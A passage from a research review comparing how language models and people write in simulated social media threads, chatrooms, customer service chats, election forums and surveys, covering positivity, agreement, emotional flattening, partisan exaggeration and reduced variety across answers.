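The finding that size does not help rests on one model, Llama 3.1 70B, which did no better than the smaller models and sometimes did worse. But it was a base model, so the study did not test a large assistant model. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) draws on 35 larger open models of up to 70 billion parameters and predicts that most simulations of opinions and behaviour will improve quickly with scale. Those tasks concern what people think and choose, so a larger model could do better on them and still write in a recognisable style.

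### Why the studies disagree about fine-tuning

Münker and colleagues found that fine-tuning brought replies closer to human ones on every measure, but in the broader study its effects were mixed. The choice of starting model explains much of this conflict. Münker and colleagues fine-tuned an instruction-tuned model, and the models that tended to benefit in the broader study were also instruction-tuned.

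The prompts differed as well. Pagan and colleagues added fine-tuning last, when the prompt already contained a persona, ten examples and retrieved posts, and they never tested it alone. Münker and colleagues compared fine-tuning with a prompt containing three old replies. Schwager and colleagues found that fine-tuning helped less when the prompt already contained the user's past replies. Without any information about the user, it reduced the distance in meaning between Llama's English replies and the real ones from 0.615 to 0.418. With the past replies, it reduced the distance from 0.428 to 0.399.

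The choice of measure probably explains less. Making averages similar is easier than making text hard to detect, because a classifier can use any clue that remains. But Münker and colleagues' classifier also detected fine-tuned replies less reliably than prompted ones, and *When Detection Fails* reports a drop of nearly 30 points in detection accuracy for tweets from a fine-tuned GPT-4o.

Language and platform matter more. When Schwager and colleagues tested three models on Luxembourgish news comments, fine-tuning corrected the length of the replies but moved all three models further from the real comments in meaning. Pagan and colleagues found a similar trade-off between form and meaning with their prompts.

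The poor results for fine-tuned base models are harder to explain. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found that base models were the better starting point for fine-tuning models to write like chatbot users. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text more accurately. Before fine-tuning, their base model predicted users' messages worse than its instruction-tuned version, with a perplexity of 48 against 21, even when both were given the user's intent. Fine-tuning lowered the base model's perplexity to 4.3.

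Naous and colleagues trained all of the model's parameters on about a million examples. Pagan and colleagues trained far fewer parameters and tested the result with a long, structured prompt. Either difference could have hurt the performance of Pagan and colleagues' base models, but no experiment has separated the two effects.

### Newer models

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of this benchmark on frontier models, the most capable available. The closest social media study is *ThreadBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which compares simulated Reddit threads with real ones on 12 metrics, including repetition, politeness, disagreement and variation in length. A simulator passes a metric when two statistical tests find no significant difference between 150 generated and 150 real threads.

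Two existing simulators passed 0 to 17% of the metrics, even with the 2026 models gpt-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Yu and colleagues then built a method that plans a discussion from a real thread, writes up to three drafts and combines their best branches. It passed 58 to 100% of the metrics with the two newer models, depending on the subject, but only 17 to 42% with the older gpt-4o-mini.

The method chooses branches using the same kinds of metrics that are later used to evaluate the result, which inflates the top scores. With a single draft, the newer models passed 25 to 67%, well above gpt-4o-mini's 17 to 33%. Newer models can therefore imitate Reddit much better when the method guides them enough. Tone remained a weak point, and gpt-5.4-mini's share of polite comments still differed from that of real threads on most subjects.

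Stronger models have been tested as simulated chatbot users, and under ordinary prompts their writing still differs widely from people's. GPT-5.6-Sol did best among the prompted assistants that Gul and colleagues tested, but only 10.2% of its conversations passed their naturalness check, even though passing required just one of three detectors to classify a conversation as human.

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) measured behaviour instead of style in *MIMESIS*. An assistant built on GPT-5.5 completed 63.6% of its tasks with real users, but 82.4 to 84.4% when Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user. *MIMESIS* attributes the difference to simulated users being more cooperative and explicit than real ones.

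## Simulated chatrooms and customers: agreement that grows with the group

In the comparisons so far, a model usually wrote a single reply to something a person had written. In a social simulation, models also answer each other, so one model's cheerful message becomes part of the next one's prompt. Researchers use such simulations to study, for example, how rumours spread or how a crowd reacts to a shortage. If every message is slightly too agreeable, a long exchange could drift much further from human behaviour than any single reply.

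In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in chatrooms, each filled with copies of one model. They compared eight models with people and concluded that the models create "Utopian" societies, in which everyone is polite, agrees and stays on topic.

### The chatrooms and the human chats

The eight models were GPT-4o, o3 and an older model from OpenAI, three Llama models from Meta, and two models from DeepSeek. In each chat, copies of one model played between two and eight people. Each copy, or agent, received a description of its character, the topic and the chat so far, then wrote two or three sentences or stayed silent. The agents took turns in a fixed order until the chat reached a set number of messages (30 for groups of up to five). Of the 50 topics, 30 were debate questions, such as whether national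 security requires government surveillance.

The human text came from PersonaChat and TopicalChat, two collections of chats between pairs of paid crowd workers. In PersonaChat, each worker chatted as an invented person, based on a short description. In TopicalChat, the workers read articles and facts about subjects such as sport and politics, then discussed them for at least 20 turns.

### More positive, with less disagreement

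Bian and colleagues measured tone with VADER. Nearly every model scored higher than the people in both collections. The one exception was o3, which did not differ from the people in TopicalChat. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, which work through a problem before they answer, were less positive than the other six. (The same paper links the skew to preference data, in which the better-rated answers were also more positive.)

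LIWC counts were consistent with this, as the models' messages contained fewer words of disagreement and negation than people's. Emotional words overall made up a larger share of people's messages. The models' higher sentiment scores, despite their smaller share of emotional words, suggest that the models left out negative feeling at least as much as they added positive feeling, much as ChatGPT did in early 2023.

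Length may explain part of the difference in sentiment. The prompt asked the models for two or three sentences, while the crowd workers had no such instruction. Three friendly sentences usually get a higher VADER score than one. Length affects LIWC's percentages less.

The human baseline is a bigger problem. The crowd workers were strangers with nothing at stake, whose job was to have a pleasant chat. People arguing about a school closure or a missing refund would probably be far more negative, so the study may understate how much models differ from people in such settings. The models used fewer words of disagreement than the workers, even though the models were often debating while the workers talked about hobbies and news. But the data include no human quarrels, so they can't be used to measure how large the gap would be in a real argument.

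*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) provides a better baseline for disagreement. In the study, 697 groups of four Americans discussed controversial statements, such as "Euthanasia can be justified." Each participant privately rated their agreement from 1 to 6, exchanged posts and chat messages with the other three, and rated it again. Models then played the same people, starting from their real opinions and reasons.

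Opinions moved closer together in both the human and model groups, but much more among the models. The standard deviation of a group's private ratings, which measures how spread out they are, fell by 0.10 in the human groups and by 0.34 in groups played by Llama 3.1 8B. For public posts, it fell by 0.08 and 0.18, with wide margins of error. The model also moved too readily towards its conversation partner's opinion. In one discussion, a participant who distrusted mainstream news stayed at 1 throughout, while the model playing them wrote that its view had changed and ended at 6. After fine-tuning on human discussions, the standard deviation of the model groups' private ratings fell by 0.06, slightly less than in the human groups.

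A simulated conflict would therefore tend to end in agreement whether or not anyone intervened. A researcher testing a mediation technique on such groups could credit the mediator with a settlement the models would have reached anyway. Running the same conflict without a mediator would expose the mistake, but if both versions end in near-total agreement, the simulation still can't show whether mediation works.

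### The lasting hold of the first topic

Bian and colleagues also tracked how long a subject stayed in the conversation. A program picked out the keywords in each message and gave each one a weight. The researchers added up a keyword's weights across the chat and divided by the number of messages. For example, in a chat of 30 messages, a keyword with a weight of 0.5 in 15 of them would score 0.25, while one with the same weight in a single message would score about 0.02.

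Keywords introduced in the first seven turns scored higher in the model chats than in the human ones. The two reasoning models relied less on the keywords of the opening message than the other models did. Consecutive messages in the model chats were also more similar in meaning than those in the human chats, and the model chats became more repetitive as they went on.

The instructions probably caused some of this persistence. Every prompt repeated the topic and told the agent to stay silent if its contribution would be irrelevant, while the PersonaChat workers had to bring in details about their characters, which would change the subject. The difference in length favoured the human chats, which averaged about 15 messages in PersonaChat and 22 in TopicalChat, because a passing mention counts for more in a shorter chat. The models' early keywords still scored higher.

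A sample chat by o3 shows both the agreement and the persistence. Five characters of different ages, jobs and religions discuss whether scientists should bring back extinct species by cloning. All five begin by saying that protecting living species should come first, and by the fifteenth message they have all accepted a small trial with safeguards. They spend the other half of the chat organising a volunteer day at a turtle wetland, with snacks, a first-aid station and a salsa playlist, and nobody objects to anything in either half.

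Yet o3 was the model whose sentiment came closest to that of people. A model can therefore have a realistic average tone and still never disagree.

The agents' tendency to stay on the first topic could make a simulated panic spread too far or not far enough, depending on the researcher's choice of opening message. If the chat opens with a rumour about empty shelves, the agents may keep discussing it long after real people would have moved on. If the rumour comes up in the middle of another conversation, they may give it too little attention.

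### Too many professionals

For half of the chats, the models invented the characters themselves. The prompt asked for people who were "ordinary, common, diverse" and reflected real social patterns. Bian and colleagues sorted the characters' jobs into international categories and compared the distribution with estimates for the world's workforce. They also counted how often each category's job titles appear in Google Books, as a rough guide to the text that models learn from.

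| Occupation | World's workers | Characters invented by models | Job mentions in books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 10.4% | 26.6% to 62.2% | 52.2% |
| Managers | 3.5% | up to 13.5% | 13.6% |
| Farm, forestry, fishery and elementary workers | 40.2% | 0.7% to 6.4% | 1.7% |

(Elementary workers include cleaners and labourers.)

The book counts suggest that models overproduce the jobs people write about most. But comparing the models' output with the world average exaggerates the error if the characters live in a rich country, as all five in the sample chat do. Rich countries have a larger share of professionals and a far smaller share of farm workers. The lowest figure for professionals, 26.6%, may be close to the real share in the United States, but 62.2% is clearly too high.

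The characters' jobs would matter in a simulated shortage or evacuation. A town full of teachers, nurses and software engineers has steady salaries and some savings, but it lacks people who cannot afford to stock up or who lose a day's pay if they stay at home. Those people's behaviour may determine how the crisis develops. Researchers can avoid this error by assigning jobs from census data instead of asking a model to invent them.

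### How a small skew accumulates

An invented example shows how a slight positive skew can grow when models answer each other. Suppose that tone runs from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), and that each reply keeps a share a of the previous message's tone and adds a small push b:

tₙ₊₁ = a × tₙ + b

The tone stops changing when t = a × t + b, so it settles at

t = b / (1 − a)

With a = 0.8 and b = 0.1, the replies after a neutral opening message have tones of 0.1, 0.18, 0.24 and so on, levelling off at 0.5. This limit is five times the shift from a single reply, so a skew that is hard to detect in one message could dominate a long chat.

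If the chat begins with a frightened message at −0.8, the tone is slightly positive by the fifth reply. A simulated panic would therefore fade within minutes unless the researcher kept adding bad news. People in a real panic might instead add a little fear with each reply. With b = −0.1 and the same carry-over, the tone would settle at −0.5. A difference of 0.2 in what each reply adds would then grow to a difference of 1.0 in the tone where the conversations settle.

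Agreement between models does seem to follow a rule of this form. Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, gave two copies of a model opposing views and had them talk for ten rounds. Let r be the chance that a disagreeing pair agrees in the next round, and q the chance that an agreeing pair disagrees. The share of pairs in agreement, p, then changes as follows:

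pₙ₊₁ = (1 − q − r) × pₙ + r

It settles at r / (q + r). Across three models and five sets of questions, this rule's predictions were off by about 7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for predictions that assumed a constant share. Agreement therefore rises and then levels off. Simhi and colleagues studied stated decisions, not tone, and had no human pairs for comparison.

### Larger groups or longer chats

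Bian and colleagues report that tone also becomes more positive as groups grow. They tested one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, in groups of up to 32. Sentiment rose steadily in groups larger than five. Consecutive messages became less alike as groups grew from two to four, then more alike in larger groups.

The larger groups also had longer chats. The limit was 30 messages for groups of two to five, 50 for eight and 150 for 32. Sentiment began to rise steadily at the same group size at which the chats began to get longer, so length could explain the result as well as group size does.

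The invented example above shows how. Its formula doesn't include group size, yet the average tone would be 0.43 over 30 messages and 0.49 over 150, because the neutral start counts for less in a longer chat. The chats also couldn't end early. If agents ran out of things to say, the program kept prompting them until the chat reached its limit, and they could fill the remaining messages with thanks and encouragement.

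*The Social Laboratory* (2025) suggests that length alone has a small effect on agreement. Average agreement between its debating agents rose only from 0.880 after three rounds to 0.892 after seven. But that experiment used an even smaller Llama model, and agreement was already so high that it had little room to grow. Comparing groups of 5 and 32 over the same number of messages would separate the two explanations.

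*Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) classified the sentiment of 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agents calmed negative exchanges, as replies to negative messages were neutral 53% of the time, negative 30% and positive 17%. But they did not become more cheerful as the conversation continued. In a thread, 28% of first replies were positive, compared with 19% of later ones.

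One reason may be that the agents barely converse. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) also found mostly agreeable and neutral posts, but described the site as closer to a collection of blogs than a network of relationships. Ben chaabane and colleagues found only a weak link between the sentiment of a message and its reply. If a were 0.15 in the invented example, the same push would settle at only 0.12. Positivity should therefore build up most in simulations where agents read and answer each other closely, as they did in the chatrooms. The claim that positivity grows with group size remains poorly supported.

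### Customers who do not complain

A simulated customer can be too polite even when no other models reinforce its politeness. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced OmniBehavior, a benchmark built from the records of 200 users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. It covers 2.12 million interactions over three months in 2025, including videos watched, searches, purchases and conversations with customer service. A model receives a user's profile and history and predicts what the user does or writes next.

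For the customer service conversations, Chen and colleagues used a language model to label each message as negative, neutral or positive. Real customers were often strongly negative, while the simulated ones were mostly neutral or positive. The researchers also had a model score messages from 0 to 4 on five dimensions of style:

- politeness markers, such as thanks and apologies;
- hedging, such as "could you" or "perhaps";
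- blame avoidance;
- emotional control, from insults and exclamation marks to complete calm;
- face-saving, or how far the message respects the other side's position.

Simulated customers scored higher on all five, although the models were prompted to reflect the user's style and current emotions. Their typical phrases included "I would like" and "may I ask", whereas real customers wrote "refund", "broken", "fake" and "hurry up". The actual gap may be larger, because Chen and colleagues removed messages that a model had flagged as harmful, such as hate speech, and this may have removed some of the angriest complaints.

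One of their examples shows the opposite. A customer whose electric comb had not arrived had already threatened to have the platform fine the shop. The customer's next message only asked why the comb had not been shipped since 22 September. In its place, nine of the 11 models wrote about a complaint, a report or a fine, and GPT-4o asked whether the staff were pretending to be deaf. Only Gemini 3 Flash began with "Sorry". Models can evidently continue, and even exaggerate, anger that is already in the prompt, but they may have more trouble starting an angry conversation.

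The simulated users were also too active and too alike. Real users liked, bought or otherwise responded positively less than 10% of the time, and some models greatly overestimated this rate. In a simulation of panic buying, the extra activity could inflate purchases while the positive tone hid the fear behind them. The similarity between users matters more in simulations of service failures, because a few furious customers may do most of the damage to a company's reputation, and a population of average customers would not include them.

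Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how simulated customers affect a test of customer service software. They paid 451 people to play airline and shop customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. Both groups talked to the same assistant, built on GPT-5.2. As a simulated customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports a similar gap, with polite expressions in 39.2% of simulated customers' messages and 19.9% of people's.

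The assistant completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, partly because simulated customers were more polite, but also because they gave more details at once and were less likely to accuse the assistant when something went wrong. A company that tested its refund system this way would overestimate how well it handles confused or angry customers, and could also misjudge how satisfied they are. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations, it gave higher scores than people did for willingness to use the assistant again, but slightly lower scores for task success. Real failures would probably widen these gaps, since the paid participants had not lost any luggage or money.

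Asking simulated customers to be less polite has had mixed results. In *Lost in Simulation*, this request brought the assistant's success rates closer to those with real people for some of the groups that had differed most. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a more detailed prompt based on their own findings. Some features of its messages became more human, but its overall likeness to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and the assistant's success rates moved further from those with real customers.

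## Climate and election threads: softened emotion and cases of exaggeration

A simulated customer who writes "may I ask" where a real one writes "hurry up" may be friendlier than the real one, or only less heated. Average sentiment scores often can't separate the two. Suppose that a model turns a human tone t, again on a scale from −1 to 1, into

t′ = k × t + b

The push b makes every text more positive by the same amount. The factor k changes intensity, so a value below 1 makes angry texts less angry and joyful texts less joyful (emotional flattening), while a value above 1 makes both more extreme.

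If five human replies have tones of −0.9, −0.7, −0.5, 0.1 and 0.5, their average is −0.3. Halving the intensity of every reply raises the average to −0.15, and so does adding 0.15 to each. Because political talk online is often negative, softening emotion can look like adding cheer. The two changes can be told apart by the joyful reply, which falls from 0.5 to 0.25 when intensity is halved but rises to 0.65 when 0.15 is added. The distinction also matters for polarisation, because halving intensity halves the spread between the replies, while adding 0.15 to each leaves it unchanged.

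Researchers can vary emotional intensity and positivity separately. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) includes five versions of a post about a career change, all with the same facts. A model rated their emotional intensity between 1.8 and 6.0 on a seven-point scale, but its positivity ratings differed by only 0.7.

### Climate posts on Twitter and Reddit

In *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tracked several emotions, including joy, through discussions of climate change. They sampled 12,200 texts from Twitter and 10,900 from Reddit. Four models (Gemma, Llama 3, Llama 3.3 and Claude) then either continued each text as its author or replied to it.

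When a text expressed anger, disgust, fear or sadness, the models' output tended to be more neutral, and sometimes expressed joy or surprise. Emotional intensity generally fell, and the shift towards neutral was stronger in replies than in continuations.

An earlier version of the paper with the same title (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail on joy for two models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3 70B. Both produced texts that scored lower for joy and optimism than the human originals, although the overall test for joy was significant only on Twitter. These scores would have risen if the models had simply made the texts more positive, so the drop suggests that they flattened the emotion.

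The same version nevertheless reported a bias towards positive emotion in replies. The classifier labelled the replies to more than half of the negative Reddit texts as positive, usually as anticipation or optimism. Like the emotion classifier in the study of replies on X, it had no neutral label, and Fan and colleagues counted anticipation as positive. A flat forecast such as "Sea levels will keep rising this century" could therefore easily count as positive. In the published version, which has a neutral category, replies mainly shifted towards neutral, so much of the earlier positivity probably came from the labels.

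The results for anger are harder to interpret. In the earlier version, Gemma wrote angry continuations for 39% of joyful Reddit texts. The published abstract describes a strong tendency to moderate negative emotions, but the paper's discussion of limitations reports that the overall share of angry text rose in all cases. Both can be true if the models calm many angry posts but also continue some neutral ones with angry text. In a set of 1,000 posts with 700 neutral and 100 angry ones, for example, half of the angry posts might lead to neutral text and a tenth of the neutral posts to angry text. The number of angry texts would then rise from 100 to at least 120.

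The evidence for flattening has two weaknesses. In the earlier version, the researchers measured an emotion's intensity by the classifier's probability for it. A classifier can be 95% sure that "I'm glad" is joyful even though the joy is mild. A longer text with mixed feelings may score low on all of them. The researchers also compared each model's reply with the post it answered, not with a human reply to that post. Human replies to a furious post may also be calmer than the post. The models received the post without any instruction, as if a user had typed it into a chatbot, so the replies show how an assistant answers people more than how it imitates them.

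A researcher who modelled the climate debate with such replies would underestimate both the hostility between the camps and the enthusiasm within them. If both sides lose half their intensity, the difference in tone between them also halves, and a bitter dispute may seem nearly settled.

Models must do more than flatten emotion, because flattening alone would leave neutral text neutral. In *Emotion Diffusion in Real and Simulated Social Graphs*, Qiang (2025) asked a model for neutral replies to a neutral message, and a classifier labelled 26 of the 31 replies positive, though the test was very small. Most models were also more positive than people in the chatrooms that Bian and colleagues studied.

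Models' answers can be more positive than people's but less emotionally engaged. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) compares people's answers with those of models playing personas. The models used words such as "harmony" and "support" more often and "violence" and "corruption" less often, which raised their sentiment scores, but the study describes their answers as less emotionally engaged. Models can also make text more emotional. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models that revised essays added emotional words of most kinds, with slightly larger increases for positivity and trust, while human revisions usually changed each emotion by less than 5%.

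### Simulated partisans on X

In some settings, models exaggerate the people they imitate. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,186 real users who had discussed the 2024 US presidential election on X. They used a larger and a smaller model from each of Google, Mistral and DeepSeek. Each model replied in no more than 100 characters to the same posts that the real user had answered.

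The researchers compared two prompts. One gave only a number for the user's political leaning, from −1 (left) to 1 (right). The other gave the user's names, short biography and 30 past tweets, without stating the leaning.

They scored toxicity with Perspective API, a Google tool that looks for rude or disrespectful comments likely to drive someone out of a discussion. About 5% of the real replies scored above 0.6, the threshold for counting as toxic. When the prompt gave only the political leaning, all six models wrote few toxic replies. When it included the past tweets, toxic replies became more common, and both Google models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3, exceeded the human 5%. (The models' exact shares appear only in a chart.) The comparison by Pagan and colleagues left open whether models or people were more toxic, but here it depended on the prompt.

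Nudo and colleagues also ranked each generated reply against the 30 tweets in its prompt. If t is the reply's toxicity and r₁ to r₃₀ are the scores of the tweets, the rank is

P(t) = (number of tweets with rⱼ ≤ t) / 30

If a model kept to the user's usual range, its replies would rank above and below the middle about equally often, but nearly all the models ranked above it more often. The Google models had a sharp peak at the top rank, where a reply is at least as toxic as the most toxic of the 30 tweets. These posts may also have provoked the real users more than usual, so the ranks alone don't prove exaggeration. The comparison with the 5% baseline is stronger evidence because people and models answered the same posts.

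The models also overused emojis and hashtags. The table covers replies that a classifier labelled as favouring the Democrats.

| Author of the replies | Emojis, leaning only | Emojis, past tweets | Hashtags, leaning only | Hashtags, past tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.6% | 32.1% | 34.9% | 13.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 11.4% | 63.2% | 50.7% | 32.3% |
| Mistral 123B | 26.3% | 50.8% | 33.7% | 50.8% |
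| Mistral 7B | 86.6% | 81.2% | 80.1% | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 38.8% | 65.7% | 82.8% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek V2 7B | 39.4% | 58.9% | 70.4% | 66.2% |

Among the real replies in this group, 12.5% had an emoji and 3.7% had a hashtag. Nudo and colleagues argue that exaggeration grows when the prompt contains the user's own tweets. This holds for emojis in five of the six models. But adding the tweets made hashtags less common in four of the six, so a political label alone was enough to produce too many of them.

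DeepSeek's choice of symbols was also stereotyped. It used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as real users, and hashtags such as #MAGA up to 10 to 15 times as often. But it used #kamalaistheproblem and #oldmantrump slightly less often than real users. These are only a few examples, but they suggest that the model exaggerated support for a candidate more than attacks on one.

One generated reply combines agreement with exaggeration. A post attacked people who refused to vote for Biden, and the real user disagreed with it. When a smaller model related to Gemini imitated that user, its reply began with "Exactly!" and then called Biden a menace. The reply reflected the user's politics but not their disagreement with the post.

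For polarisation, the most serious error is the loss of neutral replies. In the real data, 48% of replies favoured neither party. DeepSeek V3 came close, at 54%, when it was given only the political leaning, but its share fell to under 8% when it was given the past tweets. A researcher who chose the second prompt because it reproduces partisans' views better would get a simulated public with almost no neutral voices.

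### Missing dissent in the 2016 election forums

Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo (2025), in *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations*, also gave a model users' past comments, but found too little disagreement in what it wrote. They used two Reddit forums from the 2016 US election, r/The_Donald and r/HillaryClinton, each supporting one candidate. They removed a real comment from a thread and had GPT-4 Turbo write a replacement, based on the thread so far and the user's comments from 2015. The data included 5,488 comments by 387 users in r/The_Donald and 5,220 by 100 users in r/HillaryClinton.

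When the model had no history to work from, 1.8% of its comments in Trump's forum and 0.6% in Clinton's opposed the forum's candidate. With the real histories, almost none did, although 22.3% of the histories in Trump's forum and 11.0% in Clinton's opposed the candidate. The histories are an imperfect baseline, because the real comments that the model had to replace were more neutral.

The researchers then replaced the histories with an invented comment. More than half of the model's comments were favourable when the invented comment supported the candidate, but fewer than 30% were hostile when it was hostile. Cirulli and colleagues suggest that training assistants to be helpful may explain this reluctance to dissent.

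The invented comments may have contributed to the weak effect. The one against Trump refers to his "entire time in office", but the threads date from 2016, before he became president. GPT-4 also classified the comments it had written, so the count depended partly on what it labelled as opposition.

At most about 1% of the generated comments were violent. This figure can't be compared with the 5% of replies on X that were toxic, because a toxic comment can be rude without being violent.

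A simulation built on these comments would make each forum look more united than it was. It would also be of little use for studying how such forums treat members who disagree, because the model rarely generates dissenting comments.

### Hostility towards humans on Chirper

On Chirper.ai, a social network similar to X, every user is a model with a memory of its earlier activity. Most start with a backstory, a short description of their character. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed 7 million English posts by 32,000 of these agents from April 2023 to May 2024. Toxic discussion of humans was the seventh most popular topic, and 31% of the agents posted something toxic at least once.

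These figures sound worse than they are. The agents wrote more than 200 posts each on average, and a single toxic post was enough for an agent to be counted. If each of the 9,813 agents counted had written only one, about 0.14% of all posts would have been toxic. The true share is higher because many wrote several, but the 31% doesn't show that the site was more hostile than X. The hashtag #KillAllHumans involved only 91 agents, compared with 1,833 for #AIRights.

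Posts about humans also showed mixed emotions, with 25.5% less joy, 5% more anger and 12.5% more optimism than posts overall. Most agents that discussed humans were either strongly for or strongly against them. Moltbook, the other all-AI network, had mostly agreeable and neutral posts, so hostility is not a general feature of such sites.

Hashemi and Macy report that the agents were more politically polarised than people, scoring 0.78 compared with 0.33 to 0.42 in human networks. Yet the agents were less inclined to follow their own side. On a scale where 0 means no preference for similar accounts, they scored 0.13 and people 0.58. By another measure, however, there were fewer links between the camps than in human networks. A researcher who treated Chirper as a model of human society would overestimate how extreme the camps are, and might conclude from the preference scores that contact across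 party lines does nothing to moderate opinions.

### Why the direction varies

The clearest evidence comes from the two prompts on X, because the models and the posts stayed the same. A leaning of 0.8 indicates which side a user is on, while thirty tweets also show whether that user swears. A model that picks out the most striking features of those tweets will swear too often. Nudo and colleagues suggest that examples of this kind can weaken the model's safety training.

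Past comments did not have this effect in the 2016 forums, where both the model and the setting were different. In a forum devoted to one candidate, a model that tends to agree with the previous speaker will support that candidate, whatever the user's history. On X, the same tendency would lead it to support whoever wrote the post, unless the examples were strong enough to override it. In the forums, the model also wrote more negative comments under negative posts, especially in Trump's forum. The two election studies can't separate the effect of the platform from that of the model, because neither ran its models on both platforms. The climate study used the same models on both. In the earlier version by Fan and colleagues, Gemma's replies leaned towards anticipation and optimism on Reddit, but towards anger and anticipation on Twitter.

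The persona determines which stereotype the model exaggerates, and some of these stereotypes are cheerful. In *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026), generated posts about disability contained more words of joy and trust than posts by Reddit users, and words such as "grateful", "proud" and "passionate" were typical of the generated posts. The study links this to a familiar story of triumph over adversity, which leaves out the frustrations and unequal treatment that disabled people face.

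On Chirper, an agent's backstory mattered more than the accounts it was connected to. A classifier given only the backstory predicted whether an agent was for or against humans with an F1 score of 80 out of 100. Adding the posts and opinions of connected accounts raised the score to 83. In *Harm in AI-Driven Societies*, Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara (2026) found that agents on the site were more likely to write toxic replies to toxic posts, but that a substantial part of the toxicity arose without such exposure.

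Instructions can also reduce hostility. Hashemi and Macy asked 500 agents that had posted toxic messages whether they would share one of those messages again. Agents whose prompt told them to consider the possible harm first were 43% less willing, though they stated only an intention.

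## Survey answers and YouTube comments: more topics in each text, less variety across texts

Münker and colleagues found that model replies on X were more topically diverse, which could mean that each reply touched on more subjects or that the replies differed more from one another. A study using a survey about drones measured both kinds of variety in the same answers. Each model answer covered more topics than the human answers did, but the model answers differed less from one another.

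### Answers to a survey about drones

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) studied how often paid survey participants use a chatbot to write their answers. In July and August 2025 they recruited 250 people in the United States through the crowdsourcing sites Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them about drones and privacy. One open-ended question was how drone operators should handle the data they collect. Two researchers read the answers and noted every theme in each, such as a wish to have the data deleted.

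The survey page also recorded what participants copied and pasted. Xu and Malkin flagged people as AI users if they had copied a passage from the survey and pasted one from elsewhere, had pasted something for every open question, or admitted using AI. For most of the analysis, they excluded 51 people for whom they had disabled copying and pasting. They flagged 46 of the remaining 199.

| | Flagged as AI-written | Other answers |
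|---|---|---|
| Median number of themes | 4 | 1 |
| Median length | 31 words | 12 words |
| Mean cosine similarity within the group | 0.535 | 0.347 |
| Mean overlap in wording within the group | 0.125 | 0.099 |

A typical flagged answer named four times as many themes as a typical unflagged one, yet the flagged answers were more alike in meaning and wording. Despite their longer lists, fewer of them asked for the participant's data to be deleted (11.1%, against 29.6% of unflagged answers).

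The narrowness is easier to see when a question calls for a single answer. Asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 flagged participants chose a scientist, compared with one unflagged participant. Alan Turing came up six times and Leonardo da Vinci five. The unflagged participants most often named someone close to them, such as a relative who had died. Counting categories would understate the variety in those answers, because people who name their grandmother are each thinking of a different woman.

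Xu and Malkin could not be certain who had used AI. Their rules would wrongly flag someone who wrote every answer in a separate program and pasted it in, and would miss someone who retyped a chatbot's answer. They also could not distinguish an answer written entirely by a chatbot from one that a chatbot had only tidied up.

The difference between the two sites is a bigger problem. In the standard version of the survey, the rules flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. These percentages imply that 41 of the 46 flagged participants came from Mechanical Turk and 145 of the 153 others from Prolific, so comparing AI answers with human ones is nearly the same as comparing the two sites. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together. If one person filled in ten surveys with the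 same chatbot and the same request, the ten answers would be unusually similar. This could have inflated the figure of 0.535, but it would not explain why each answer named more themes.

Length explains part of the difference in the number of themes. The typical unflagged answer had one theme in 12 words, and at that rate a 31-word answer would have two or three. This rough calculation from medians suggests that more than half of the extra themes could come from the extra words.

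### Counting the same answers in two ways

An invented example shows how both results can be true. Eight people answer the question about drone data, and each names a different theme: deletion, consent, encryption, a ban on selling the data, short storage times, no filming of homes, clear notice, or access to one's own recordings. Eight chatbot answers each list the same four: deletion, consent, encryption and clear notice.

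| | Eight people | Eight model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Themes per answer | 1 | 4 |
| Mentions of a theme in total | 8 | 32 |
| Distinct themes in the set | 8 | 4 |
| Chance that two answers share a theme | 0% | 100% |

The model's answers have more variety within each text than people's answers do, but less variety across texts. The model therefore looks four times as diverse as people if a researcher counts themes per answer, but half as diverse if they count distinct themes across all answers.

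The comparison also depends on the number of answers. The first model answer contains all four of the model's themes, while each human answer adds one new theme. After one answer each, the model has covered four themes and the people one. Both have covered four after four answers each, and the people have covered more from the fifth answer on. Real people would overlap more than these eight do, but a small sample would still make the model look more varied than a large one would.

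### Comments on 7,500 YouTube videos

Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, avoided two weaknesses of the drone survey. They generated the model comments themselves, so they knew which texts came from a model, and they matched these comments in length to the human ones.

The researchers chose about 7,500 YouTube videos from news, pop culture and technology channels. The human comments date from mid-2018 to mid-2019, before chatbots could have written many of them. The researchers had 35 models from nine developers comment on the same videos, based on the title, channel, date and a summary. They requested comments in batches, so each model had the earlier comments from the batch in its context and could avoid repeating them.

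The team compared the sets of comments in three ways:

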